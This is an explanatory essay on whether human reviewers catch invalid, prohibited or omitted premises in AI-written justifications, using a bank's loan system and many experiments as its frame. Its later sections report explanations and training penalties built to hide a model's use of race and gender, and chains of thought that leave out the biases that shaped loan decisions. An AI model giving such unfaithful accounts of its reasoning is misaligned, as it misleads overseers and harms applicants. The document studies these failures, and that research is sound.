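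The missing-premises items are closer to the bank's problem. In one example from the grading instructions, the full question is "How many students are catching up on homework?" The solution starts from a class of 24, works out that 12 are reading and 8 are playing board games, and answers 4. Those figures came from the original question, but the grader sees a version without them. A loan justification that cites layoffs mentioned nowhere in the file has the same fault.

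### What the graders caught

The human graders were 195 American adults with at least a secondary education. Each solved three problems and graded nine solutions on a scale from 0 to 3. Any grade below 3 for a flawed solution counted as a catch, whatever the grader's reason. Graders earned $10, plus ten cents for every item they got right.

| Task | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Solving a problem | 80.8% |
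| Grading a sound solution | 83.1% |
| Grading a wrong answer with invalid reasoning | 80.3% |
| Grading a right answer with invalid reasoning | 74.5% |

People therefore missed about a quarter of the invalid solutions that had right answers. A grader who checked only the answer, by solving each problem and comparing results, would have passed roughly four in five of the solutions to problems that could still be solved. People did much better than that, so most of them must have been reading the steps.

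Sun and colleagues don't report the sensitivity behind these figures, but it can be calculated from the pooled rates. The graders marked down 16.9% of sound solutions. Using that as the false-alarm rate, d′ is about 1.62 for right answers and 1.81 for wrong ones. The difference is weaker evidence than it seems that right answers make people less alert to flaws. The study had no wrong answers with sound reasoning, so both values use the same false-alarm rate and differ only because of their hit rates. A grader can also mark down a wrong answer without noticing a flaw in the reasoning. And the wrong-answer solutions contained other kinds of flaw, such as arithmetic slips and misread questions, which may be easier to see.

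Measured by d′, the mathematics graders were no better at telling good reasoning from bad than the online workers in Park and colleagues' experiment on moral judgements, though they were readier to mark reasoning down. The workers caught about half the invented details when the verdict was right, compared with the graders' 74.5%, but they flagged only 4% of clean reasoning, so their d′ comes to about 1.8.

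People were worst at catching missing steps, where they did little better than chance. If the four flaws were equally common in the human test and people caught about half the missing steps, they must have caught about 83% of the other flaws on average. That figure is the best available guide to how well they caught missing premises, but it averages three quite different flaws.

People may have noticed the missing steps and still done poorly on them. The instructions included six graded examples, and none gave a missing step as the reason for a low grade. Most readers can also easily supply the missing subtraction in Henry's case, and some may have thought that a solution without it deserved full marks. The experiment can't show whether people overlooked the gap or disagreed with the marking scheme, because it scored their grades and not their reasons.

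### Why a bank should expect lower figures

Several features of the experiment helped the graders. The instructions told them to judge the reasoning, and one example showed a fabricated premise receiving a grade of 0. Six of the nine solutions each person saw were flawed. The problems were at primary-school level, and the solutions were short.

The missing-premises items are also easier to check for a less obvious reason. The whole solution depends on the made-up figures, so anyone who tries to solve the problem gets stuck at once and finds out why. In the bank's file, the decision doesn't depend on the bad premise. Suppose the refusal at 52% also mentions layoffs that no document supports. A reviewer who works out the decision herself reaches the same refusal and has no reason to look for the layoffs. To catch them, she has to trace every claim in the justification back to the file, including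 claims that make no difference to the decision. The rates from school mathematics are therefore probably closer to an upper limit on what reviewers would catch than to a prediction of it.

Time is a partial measure of how closely people read. They took longest to solve problems and were quickest with sound solutions, so the flawed solutions slowed them down. Some of that delay may have come from noticing an error, and some from the text itself, since circular solutions are wordy and shuffled ones are hard to follow.

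### Belief bias and outcome bias

Psychologists knew long before language models that people tend to accept an argument when its conclusion is believable, which is called *belief bias*. In *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) showed people short arguments and asked whether the conclusion followed from the premises. Half of the arguments were valid, and half of each kind had believable conclusions. One ran as follows: no addictive things are inexpensive, some cigarettes are inexpensive, therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette.

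| Share of arguments accepted | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid | 71% | 10% |

People rejected nine in ten invalid arguments when the conclusion was unbelievable and fewer than three in ten when it was believable. They also rejected many more valid arguments when the conclusion was unbelievable. Evans and colleagues suggested that people accept a believable conclusion without much checking and examine an argument closely only when they doubt its conclusion.

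It is harder to tell whether believability makes people worse at logic or just readier to say yes. The table's figures give a d′ of about 0.7 for believable conclusions and 1.4 for unbelievable ones, which suggests that it makes them worse at logic. But d′ is trustworthy only if its assumptions about the bell curves hold. Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) tested those assumptions with confidence ratings in *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect With ROCs*, and concluded that believability makes people readier to accept a conclusion but has little effect on their accuracy. Park and colleagues' results fit that reading better, since their workers flagged both clean and flawed reasoning more often when the verdict was wrong. Either way, the bank's reviewers know that a refusal at 52% is right, so they will let more bad premises through than they would if the refusal looked odd.

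*Outcome bias* is a related tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey asked participants to rate medical decisions, including a surgeon's choice to perform a heart operation that kills a small percentage of patients. Participants rated this decision more favourably when told that the patient had survived than when told that he had died, though the surgeon had the same information in both versions.

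At a bank, belief bias affects the reviewer who reads the justification before the refusal letter goes out and agrees with the decision, while outcome bias affects an auditor who checks old files. If the system approved a borrower partly because of his star sign, and he has since repaid every instalment, the auditor is likely to judge the approval favourably.

### The case for trusting people with other people's arguments

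Cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber take a more hopeful view in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), arguing that reasoning evolved mainly for persuading others and judging their attempts at persuasion. On this account, people are lazy about the reasons they produce for their own views but demanding about the reasons others offer them, because anyone who accepted bad arguments would be easy to exploit. Sun and colleagues see their human results as consistent with this, since people were only about six percentage points less accurate at grading invalid solutions than at solving problems.

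*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment that supports the theory. Participants solved logic problems and wrote down their reasons. Later they judged answers and reasons presented as other people's, but on one problem the experimenters had substituted the participant's own. Among those who didn't notice the switch, more than half rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it when it had led to a wrong answer.

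A bank's reviewers may be less demanding than these participants, who thought that another person had reached a different answer from theirs and so had a reason to look for the weakness in the argument. Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts vigilance mostly when someone is pressing a person to change her mind. A reviewer who already agrees with a refusal is under no such pressure when she reads its justification, because accepting the extra premise wouldn't change her view of the decision. On this reading, the theory and belief bias both predict less scrutiny when the outcome is right, and the mathematics graders did fairly well because their instructions and bonuses gave them a motive to look for errors that people normally lack when they agree with the answer.

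### How AI models graded the solutions

Sun and colleagues gave the same grading task to reasoning models, language models trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. The models they first tested all solved at least 94.5% of the problems, but their grading varied much more. When the answer was right but the reasoning was invalid, OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, caught 25.2% of the flaws, GPT-5 caught 51.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 78.9%. Claude Fable 5 did best, catching 83.4%.

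People had higher hit rates than most of the models, but they graded only the easier problems. The models also graded solutions to competition mathematics, on which they did worse. The models marked down between 3.4% and 9.5% of sound solutions, depending on the model, while people marked down 16.9%. If GPT-5's false-alarm rate was in that range, its d′ was between about 1.35 and 1.87, compared with 1.62 for people. The same calculation gives Claude Fable 5 a d′ of at least 2.2. GPT-5's lower hit rate therefore doesn't show that it was worse than people at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, and the best model was probably better at it than they were.

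The experimenters could test directly whether the right answer caused models to accept flawed solutions, which they couldn't do with people. They took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted, raised the final answer by one, and left the reasoning unchanged. The models then rejected between 50.5% and 87.3% of them. The results were similar when the experimenters left the text unchanged and copied into the model only the internal activity that the wrong answer had produced, so many of the acceptances had depended on the right answer.

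That doesn't mean the models detected the flaw once the answer was changed, since they could reject the solution for its wrong answer alone. In one published example, a model accepted a circular solution to an algebra problem. After the answer was changed, it rejected the solution because a coefficient should have been 21, not 22, but it still didn't object to the circular argument in its reasoning. A human reviewer does the same when they send back a wrong refusal without mentioning the layoffs.

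The models' written reasoning shows how a correct answer can lead them to excuse a gap in the solution. In its reasoning on Henry's bicycle trip, DeepSeek R1 notes that the solution never uses the 15 miles, but it assumes the student must have subtracted them mentally and awards full marks. Sun and colleagues found that models made such excuses, or simply missed the flaw, on many solutions with correct answers. Both errors became much rarer when they replaced the models' internal activity for the correct answer with that for a wrong one.

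With made-up premises, though, models often seem not to detect the problem in the first place. Sun and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether a solution's reasoning was valid. With shuffled steps, the probe was right 84% of the time on a small open model that flagged only 23% of such solutions, so the model's internal activity contained evidence of the problem that its verdicts didn't reflect. With missing premises, the probe was right 66% of the time and the model 68%, so the probe did no better than the model's own verdicts. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models they probed often fail to notice that a premise is missing from the question.

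### When the verdict is wrong and the argument is invalid

The mathematics graders knew they were judging reasoning. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) measured how invalid arguments affect people who have been asked to judge something other than reasoning. The 589 participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system gave a verdict, and participants could change their rating. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation, which the language model GPT-3 had written by completing a sentence such as "This is false because". In the deceptive cases, the verdict was wrong and the explanation argued for it.

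A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased the first effect by 0.32 points and the second by 0.72. Deceptive explanations also moved people's ratings further than honest ones did, though that comparison wasn't preregistered, and people who already lean towards the truth have less room to move towards it.

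The researchers split each explanation into premises and a conclusion, and counted it as valid if the premises, when assumed true, guaranteed the verdict. An explanation made up entirely of true statements can still be invalid, so this is a test of premises that don't bear on the conclusion. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower after an invalid explanation than after a valid one. Deceptive explanations had raised belief by about that much on average, so the invalid ones apparently added nothing to the effect of the verdict itself. The researchers had not asked these participants to assess the logic.

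Danry and colleagues suggest that some readers noticed the flaw, but the results for true headlines make this less certain. Those explanations argued that a true headline was false, so readers who saw through a bad argument should have believed the headline more. Instead, belief was 0.31 points lower after invalid explanations, although a difference of that size could easily be chance. Readers may have spotted bad arguments only when the conclusion was hard to believe anyway, as belief bias would predict. Or the invalid explanations may have differed from the valid ones in some other respect, since the researchers sorted existing explanations and didn't make matched pairs. With only 28 headlines, a few unusual ones could also have affected the results considerably.

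The experiment gives a bank little reason to rely on thoughtful or knowledgeable staff. People who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether someone stops to question a first intuition, were not significantly better at resisting deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more after reading a deceptive explanation, and Danry and colleagues suspect overconfidence was the reason. The experiment used participants' own ratings of their knowledge, so this finding may not apply to a credit officer with real expertise.

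### Who appears to have written the argument

The graders in Sun and colleagues' study believed they were marking a student's homework, which may have made them less critical. In a study by Nahar and colleagues, participants rated fallacious comments as more logical when a label named a human author. The comments used eight fallacies, including appeals to tradition, authority and majority opinion. These appeals rest on premises that may well be true but give little or no support to the conclusion. In one comment, the writer argues that fear of snakes has kept many people in Nepal alive for generations, so they should stick with the tradition.

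The effect was large. Sound comments averaged 3.84 out of 5 for logical accuracy. They outscored fallacious ones by about 1.4 points with no label, but by about half a point under a human label. The effect persisted among participants who correctly recalled which label they had seen.

Mixed authorship matters more to a bank, since few lenders will send out a letter that no employee has worked on. Participants were as uncritical of fallacious comments labeled "human with AI assistance", which averaged 3.37, as of those labeled purely human. Those labeled "AI with human assistance" averaged 2.59, close to the figure for AI alone. Participants took the first label to mean that a person had come up with the ideas and AI had polished them, and the second to mean the reverse. In fact, people had written all the comments with AI assistance. If a loan officer adds her name to a justification that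 the system drafted, a colleague who checks it may therefore read it less critically than if it were labeled as the system's work.

This may be partly because people read faster when they think a person wrote the text. Participants who saw either of the two human-led labels took about 25 minutes on average, and the rest took just over 28.

Three language models released in 2025 rated the same comments, and the labels hardly affected their ratings. But all three showed a smaller gap between their ratings of sound and fallacious comments than people who saw no label. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored fallacious comments about 1.2 points below sound ones, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored them about 0.7 points below.

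Participants were, on average, highly confident in their ratings, whether or not the comment contained a fallacy and whatever the label. The people in this study who rated bad arguments too generously were about as confident as everyone else, so rechecking only the files its reviewers felt unsure about would do little to help a bank catch this kind of mistake.

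## Prohibited premises, stated openly or through a proxy

The people who graded mathematics solutions could expose a made-up figure by solving the problem themselves, but recalculating doesn't expose a prohibited premise, because a borrower's sex may help predict repayment. A reviewer has to recognise that the premise is prohibited, which is harder when the justification uses a proxy, such as attendance at a women's college. The reviewer then has to keep the premise from affecting their own decision.

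### A loan experiment with and without a proxy

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested both steps with loan applications. They started from about 14,000 real loans made through Prosper, a US website for small personal loans. The records didn't include gender, so the researchers made up a gender for each borrower, such that 60% of the men but only 40% of the women had repaid on time. They also assigned each borrower a university, and assigned the women's colleges almost entirely to women. They trained one model on data that included gender and another on data that included the university instead. Both models learned to rate women lower, the second by using the university as a proxy for gender.

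The participants were 350 American adults recruited online, of whom 119 saw applications that listed gender and 231 saw applications that listed a university. Each person rated how likely each of ten applicants, five women and five men, was to repay on time. They always saw the AI's prediction, which was favourable for two of the women and three of the men. Some also saw an explanation, a bar chart of how far each fact about the applicant had pushed the prediction up or down.

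The researchers didn't mention fairness until participants had judged all ten applicants. They then asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the AI was fair across genders, and to explain why they had disagreed with the AI in any of the cases. After that, they disclosed the bias and showed everyone ten more applicants.

This covers only part of the bank's problem. The chart is a justification of sorts that includes a prohibited premise, but participants could change only the decision, not the reasons. The experiment also had no unbiased model for comparison, so there is no false-alarm rate, and nobody can calculate how well people told fair charts from unfair ones.

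### People saw gender and missed the college

The table gives the effect of adding the bar chart during the first ten applications. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes. "Acceptance" means that the participant expected the applicant to repay on time.

| Measure | Gender listed | University listed |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the AI's fairness (1 to 5) | −0.89* | +0.11 |
| People who cited unfairness as a reason for disagreeing | +33 points* | −3 points |
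| Acceptance rate for women | −13 points* | −7 points* |
| Acceptance rate for men | −4 points | 0 |
| Women's acceptance rate divided by men's | −0.13* | −0.10* |
| Accuracy | +4 points* | +2 points* |

Many people concluded that the AI was unfair when the chart showed that it had used gender, but their opinion of its fairness hardly changed when the chart showed just as plainly that it had used the college.

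Participants' written comments suggest why. People who saw the chart often assumed that a women's college was a bad college. One wrote that such an applicant "didn't go to a good college", while others praised the co-educational ones. In fact, all the colleges were liberal arts colleges with similar rankings. People without the chart relied on their own impressions, and one had never heard of Kenyon College. Those who saw the chart had a negative bar to explain, and a poor education was an innocent explanation that came easily to mind.

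People who generally trusted AI more were less likely to see unfairness in the college version. Trust made no significant difference in the gender version, where people could see the problem without being suspicious.

### Noticing a premise and acting on it

The chart made people more likely to call the AI unfair to women, but it also made them accept fewer women. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise a biased prediction instead of challenging it. Participants' decisions were still fairer than the AI's, but by a smaller margin when they had the chart.

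Some of the effect may have been indirect. The AI predicted late repayment for three of the five women and two of the five men, so if the chart led participants to follow the AI's unfavourable predictions more often, they would have turned down more women than men. A participant could discount the gender bar and still find the other bars convincing. One participant defended an unfavourable prediction for a woman by pointing to all the negatives "aside from gender".

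Participants rated the AI's fairness after making their ten decisions, so some may have recognised the bias only when the question mentioned gender. Others wrote that they were trying to ignore gender as they decided, which shows they had recognised it earlier.

Ignoring one bar in the chart is harder than it sounds, because the reader has to add up the others and see whether the prediction changes. Even after the researchers had disclosed the bias and explained which colleges were women's colleges, one participant downgraded a women's college graduate because her chart had more negatives than positives. Without the bar for her college, the positives would have outweighed the negatives.

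A few people noticed the premise and accepted it. One reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Gender was in fact predictive in this dataset, because the researchers had made it so, and following the AI more closely made people's decisions slightly more accurate. A bank that judged the charts only by accuracy would have considered them a success.

The bank's reviewers could likewise fail at either step. One might not connect the college with sex. Another might make the connection but approve the letter anyway, and she would still pass a training quiz on proxies. The right action also depends on the file. A reviewer should uphold the refusal for the applicant at 52% but strike the college from the reasons, and should approve the loan for the applicant at 40%. Goyal and colleagues measured only changes to the decision, so their results are more informative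 about the second file than the first.

The EU's AI Act relies heavily on overseers' awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias it names. Overseers are probably subject to others. The results from participants who saw the gender bar suggest that awareness of a fault in an AI system may do little to stop people from following the system.

Overriding a biased system doesn't necessarily make decisions fairer. Goyal and colleagues describe a study published in 2024 by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, in which explanations that highlighted gendered words made people think an AI system less fair. People who thought it less fair overrode it more often, including when doing so made decisions less fair. A participant in the loan experiment could have made the same mistake by losing faith in the AI and rejecting one of the two women it had favoured.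 A reviewer who knows that a system uses a prohibited premise has a reason to distrust it, but can't tell from that alone which decisions to change.

A biased explanation may also keep influencing people after it is removed. In Wang, Liang and Yin's study of bidding for rental housing, explanations from a biased system led people to make less fair decisions, and the effect continued after the researchers removed both the predictions and the explanations. If the same happens at the bank, a loan officer who has read many letters citing the college might mark applicants down for attending it, even in files the system never assessed.

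### What disclosure changed

After the first ten applications, the researchers told all participants that the AI had predicted that 60% of the men but only 40% of the women would repay on time. They added that this broke the *80% rule*, a US guideline under which a disadvantaged group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. Some of the participants who saw applicants' universities also received a chart of how strongly each university was associated with women. The rest read only a general warning that models can discriminate through proxies, with postcode as a proxy for race as the example.

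| Listed on the application | Bar chart | Disclosure | Fairness rating | Women's acceptance rate | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | No | Bias | −0.29 | +6 points | +0.09 |
| Gender | Yes | Bias | −0.01 | +8 points* | +0.09 |
| University | No | Bias | −0.21 | +3 points | +0.04 |
| University | No | Bias and college link | −0.42* | +8 points | +0.06 |
| University | Yes | Bias | −0.43* | +7 points* | +0.10* |
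| University | Yes | Bias and college link | −0.66* | +10 points* | +0.16* |

The full disclosure helped most when people also had the bar chart, because they could then see both that the college was a proxy for sex and how much weight the AI had given it. Even so, the disclosure did little more than undo the harm the chart had done. People with the chart and the full disclosure were much more likely to call the AI unfair than people with neither a chart nor a disclosure, but their ratio of women's acceptance to men's was only 0.03 higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

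Without a bar chart, the full disclosure changed people's opinion of the AI and made their decisions slightly less accurate, but it didn't make them significantly fairer. This isn't strong evidence that a disclosure needs a chart to work, because the groups without charts were smaller (45 and 48 people, against 69 in each group with charts) and women's acceptance rate rose by a similar amount with and without charts.

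The disclosure may also have been less effective than it looks. Everybody received one, so there was no comparison group that judged ten more applicants without one. The text said that decision makers should follow the 80% rule, and some participants may have accepted a higher share of women because they took this as an instruction. However, the researchers counted "neutral" answers as agreement with the AI, including those from some people who recognised the college bias and may have meant to reject the prediction.

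A bank would find this remedy hard to copy. The researchers could disclose the link between colleges and gender because they had created it. A bank would first have to suspect that the college was a proxy for gender, then check this against data on applicants' sex, which its records may not contain. It would need the same data to disclose that the system favours men. If the bank did know about the proxy, it would usually do better to remove the college from the model than to ask reviewers to correct for it in each file. Goyal and colleagues accept this, but point out that a firm may have no access to the inner workings of a model it rents from another company.

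The general warning about proxies requires less knowledge, and people who had the bar chart made fairer decisions after reading the warning together with the bias figures. But reviewers still have to work out for themselves whether a proxy is leading to discrimination. One participant thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college and worried about discrimination, but couldn't tell from the charts whether it was happening.

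### Following a recommendation that gives no reasons

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied racially biased hiring advice that came without a justification. They gave 528 Americans four minutes per vacancy to choose three of five candidates for interview. Two qualified candidates were white men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Names and memberships of student or heritage societies indicated the candidates' race. A simulated AI system marked the candidates it recommended.

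Participants who passed over the unqualified candidate had to choose either two white men and one other candidate, or one white man and two others. For well-paid jobs, they chose two white men 49% of the time without AI advice. That rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the others. Milder biases, based on the behaviour of real models, had a proportionate effect. When the AI favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, participants favoured them 75% of the time.

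Kyra Wilson, the study's lead author, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that people were willing to accept the AI's biases unless they were obvious. But participants still followed the most one-sided advice about nine times in ten, so they may have resisted obvious bias less than this suggests. Accepting the advice may also have been more reasonable than her description implies, because the four qualified candidates were about equally good and the AI's choice could break the tie. An unbiased system picking two of the four at random would have picked two white candidates one time in six, and each participant saw only one vacancy with completely one-sided advice. Race was a premise behind the AI's recommendations, but participants could have detected it only from a pattern across many files, and they saw too few.

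The results do suggest that people can think badly of an AI system and still be influenced by its advice. Among people who rated the advice as poor, those who saw only non-white candidates recommended for a well-paid job were still about 45 percentage points less likely to choose the white majority than when they had no advice. This analysis was exploratory and needs to be repeated, but it fits the loan experiment.

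Real systems may no longer be biased in the directions that Wilson and colleagues used to set the milder biases. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 language models with 24,024 paired job postings each and found that the direction of hiring bias had reversed between model generations. Wilson and colleagues' experiment is probably still relevant, because participants followed the simulated system whichever group it favoured.

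### Professionals who saw the prohibited grades

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a summer 2023 experiment with 1,411 bank and human resources staff in Italy and Germany. These participants are more like the bank's reviewers. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. About a third had no AI support, a third had a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" system that used both.

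These reviewers did see a justification, a table that graded every characteristic. In one example, the generic system gave an applicant two plus signs for being male and his rival two minus signs for being female. The researchers also told participants that the generic system used gender and nationality and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants therefore didn't have to detect a proxy or a hidden reason.

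The professionals followed the generic system as readily as the fair one, though they didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The systems still changed who succeeded. Without AI, the professionals had favoured women over comparable men. With the fair system that preference disappeared, and with the generic system it became a preference for men. The generic system also turned their choices against Italian applicants.

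EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission team that publicised the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion for overseers who have a warning but no rule, since nobody forbade participants to use gender. Participants also earned more if the applicants they chose performed well, so most would have made more money by following the generic system. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them said that in their real jobs they put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and that they wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI system. A bank that tells its reviewers to reject any reason based on sex might get better results than the experimenters did, though this study can't show how much better.

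A more recent experiment on parole decisions tested explanations designed around a fairness criterion instead of charts of the system's reasons. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that these explanations improved decisions slightly but had no significant effect on automation bias.

### From charts to sentences

Most of this evidence is about how people review bar charts, tables of grades and bare recommendations, whereas the bank's reviewer reads prose written by a language model. A chart labels every factor, but a letter can refer to the college only as "educational background" or leave it out. A letter can also include an argument for the premise, as when the bank's system adds that graduates of the college repay late more often, and a reviewer may find a stated reason more convincing than a bar on a chart.

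An openly stated premise may be easier to deal with in prose than in a chart. "Because she is a woman" is at least as hard to miss as a bar labelled "gender", and crossing out a sentence is simpler than subtracting a bar and adding up the rest, especially when the remaining reasons settle the case by themselves. People probably miss proxies in prose as they do in charts, because they don't connect the college with sex, and a letter that names the college doesn't make that connection for them. It's much less clear whether written reasons would also make people follow biased decisions more closely.

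### When a proxy also predicts repayment

In the loan experiment, the researchers assigned colleges by gender alone, so a borrower's college indicated only their likely gender. Real proxies usually carry other information too. Goyal and colleagues mention length of credit history as a proxy for age, but a long record of repaid debts is also evidence about how someone handles debt.

Some people would let a lender use such a feature. Most useful facts about a borrower are correlated with some protected characteristic, and a lender that dropped them all would have little left to judge by. Worse predictions also hurt borrowers, since some who would have repaid are refused. When Gaudeul and colleagues removed gender and nationality themselves from their lending model, its accuracy fell from 92% to 85%. They had no separate test data, and they warn that their figures may overstate how well the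 models would do on new cases. US credit rules also moved toward allowing such features in 2026, when the CFPB dropped the effects test.

Others would forbid the feature, because it does the same harm to the protected group whatever else it measures. A 22-year-old can't have a twenty-year credit history, however careful she is with money. The lender could also use a more direct measure of what it wants to know, such as missed payments.

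A lender can narrow the disagreement by comparing borrowers who share the protected characteristic. Suppose 12% of women repay late, whether or not they graduated from a women's college, and 8% of men do. If the bank's other borrowers are half men and half women, 10% of them repay late, so graduating from a women's college appears to add two percentage points of risk. But it makes no difference among women. The college is only a proxy for sex, so neither side has a reason to allow its use.

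Now suppose that 14% of the graduates repay late and the other figures stay the same. The graduates' rate is then four points higher than everyone else's, but only two points higher than other women's. The other two points arise because the comparison group includes men. A model without data on the borrowers' sex can't separate these two parts, so it will count all four points against the graduates. Even someone who thinks the college is a legitimate predictor should object to the half of that penalty that is for being a woman, which leaves only the other half in dispute.

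No reviewer can make this calculation from a single file, and the bank can make it only if it has data on borrowers' sex. European law doesn't settle the matter either, because according to Laux and Ruschemeier, the AI Act gives no specific guidance on which types or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable. So before the bank writes the rule that reviewers apply, it has to decide for itself which doubtful features, such as length of credit history, its justifications may cite.

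## Premises that the justification leaves out

A rule about which features a justification may cite controls only what the system writes. For the small loans described so far, the 45% limit at least lets a reviewer recognise a wrong refusal. Suppose that for larger loans the bank sets no fixed limit and lets the system weigh debts, savings and work history together. The system could refuse a woman because of her college and write only that her savings are small. Her savings are small, and the policy permits both that reason and a refusal. A reviewer who checked the outcome, the facts and the premises would approve the letter.

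Reading the letter more carefully wouldn't help the reviewer. Another system that ignored the college might have refused the same woman because of her savings and produced an identical letter. To tell the two systems apart, the reviewer needs evidence from outside the letter.

### Explanations built to hide race and gender

Researchers first studied this problem by building misleading explanations on purpose. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a model should use to predict whether releasing him on bail was risky. The students most wanted the model to leave out race and gender and to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but not earlier jail terms or missed court dates.

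The model was a short set of if-then rules, so people could read it directly. Forty-one of the students saw either the rules or one of three explanations of them, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Race and gender included | Jail terms and missed court dates included | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
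| An explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| An explanation | No | No | 70% |
| An explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

All three explanations predicted the model's output correctly in more than 97% of cases. An explanation that omits race can be this accurate because other facts about a defendant act as proxies for it. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that if the model uses a prohibited fact that always has the same value as a permitted one, an explanation citing the permitted one instead will predict every output correctly and still be wrong about the premise.

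Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but a gap between 9% and 88% is unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly every student who saw the prohibited premises, race and gender, in the rules rejected the model, and most of those who accepted it hadn't seen them. Six other students could question the model interactively, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it.

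Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, kept gender out of an explanation drawn from a model's own workings. Many language-processing models compute *attention weights*, which set how much each word contributes to the model's summary of a text. Developers often highlight the words with the largest weights to explain the output. The researchers trained models to distinguish surgeons from other physicians using short biographies, and selected the data so that gender was a strong clue.

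An ordinary model put about half of its attention on words such as "Ms." and "she". The researchers then trained another version with a penalty:

penalty = −λ log(1 − a)

Here a is the share of attention on gender words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when a is zero and grows without limit as a approaches 1. In one type of model, the penalty cut the share from 50.3% to 0.08%, while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. The same type of model reached only 93.3% without the gender words, so the penalised version was evidently still using them. It could because information about gender passed to neighbouring words before the model applied its attention weights.

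Three graduate students looked at highlighted biographies and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They thought it had in 66% of cases for the ordinary model and in none for the penalised model, whose displays highlighted no gender words. Three people are too few to show how often such displays would fool reviewers in general.

### Omissions that nobody designed

A bank's supplier is unlikely to train its system to hide things from reviewers, but language models leave out premises that affect their decisions even without such training. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found this in *Biases in the Blind Spot* when they tested seven models on loan, hiring and university admission decisions. Each model wrote a *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a language model produces before its answer. The researchers changed one attribute at a time in up to 2,500 files per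 task and looked for attributes that shifted decisions but that the reasoning cited in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

Five of the seven models favoured women in loan decisions by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points without disclosing it. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 points more often, but its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. A reviewer who saw only one of these explanations would have had little reason to object.

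Even when a model mentions a feature, its justification may not show whether that feature affected the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' demographics far more often than the other models, and on loans it often dismissed them as irrelevant. It still favoured women by about two points in one of the loan tests.

Researchers have also trained such a bias into a small chat model by rewarding it for approving every Canadian applicant and rejecting every American one. The model learned to follow nationality in about 99.5% of new applications but never gave nationality as a reason. It described a small gap between income and expenses as minor for a Canadian and as a serious risk for an otherwise identical American. When the researchers kept the model's reasoning fixed and swapped the nationality in the application, about 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. This suggests that nationality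 affected the recommendations mostly by changing how the model described the applicant's finances. The stated reasons may therefore have helped produce the decision without revealing why the model gave them. The researchers described this work as preliminary, and the model was much smaller than those a bank would probably use.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarizes earlier studies as finding that reasoning models' chains of thought are more faithful than those of other models, but far from perfect. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that in one of those studies, where researchers inserted a suggested answer into the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

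Chains of thought are plausibly more informative on hard problems, because a model that can't solve a problem without writing out the steps has to write at least those steps. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that a chain of thought may be necessary for a complex task, but point out that it needn't contain everything that influenced the answer. For example, a model can mark an applicant down for her college without working through any steps, so it doesn't need to write anything about the college.

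How a feature reaches the system also affects whether the justification mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on cues about what a user would prefer. The models were less likely to state that they were following a cue if it was implied, or if it came from a software tool's output rather than the user's message. A college in an applicant's file is an implicit cue about her sex, and a bank's system may well fetch that file with a software tool. The experiment didn't involve prohibited premises, but its results give the bank no reason to expect models to disclose those more often.

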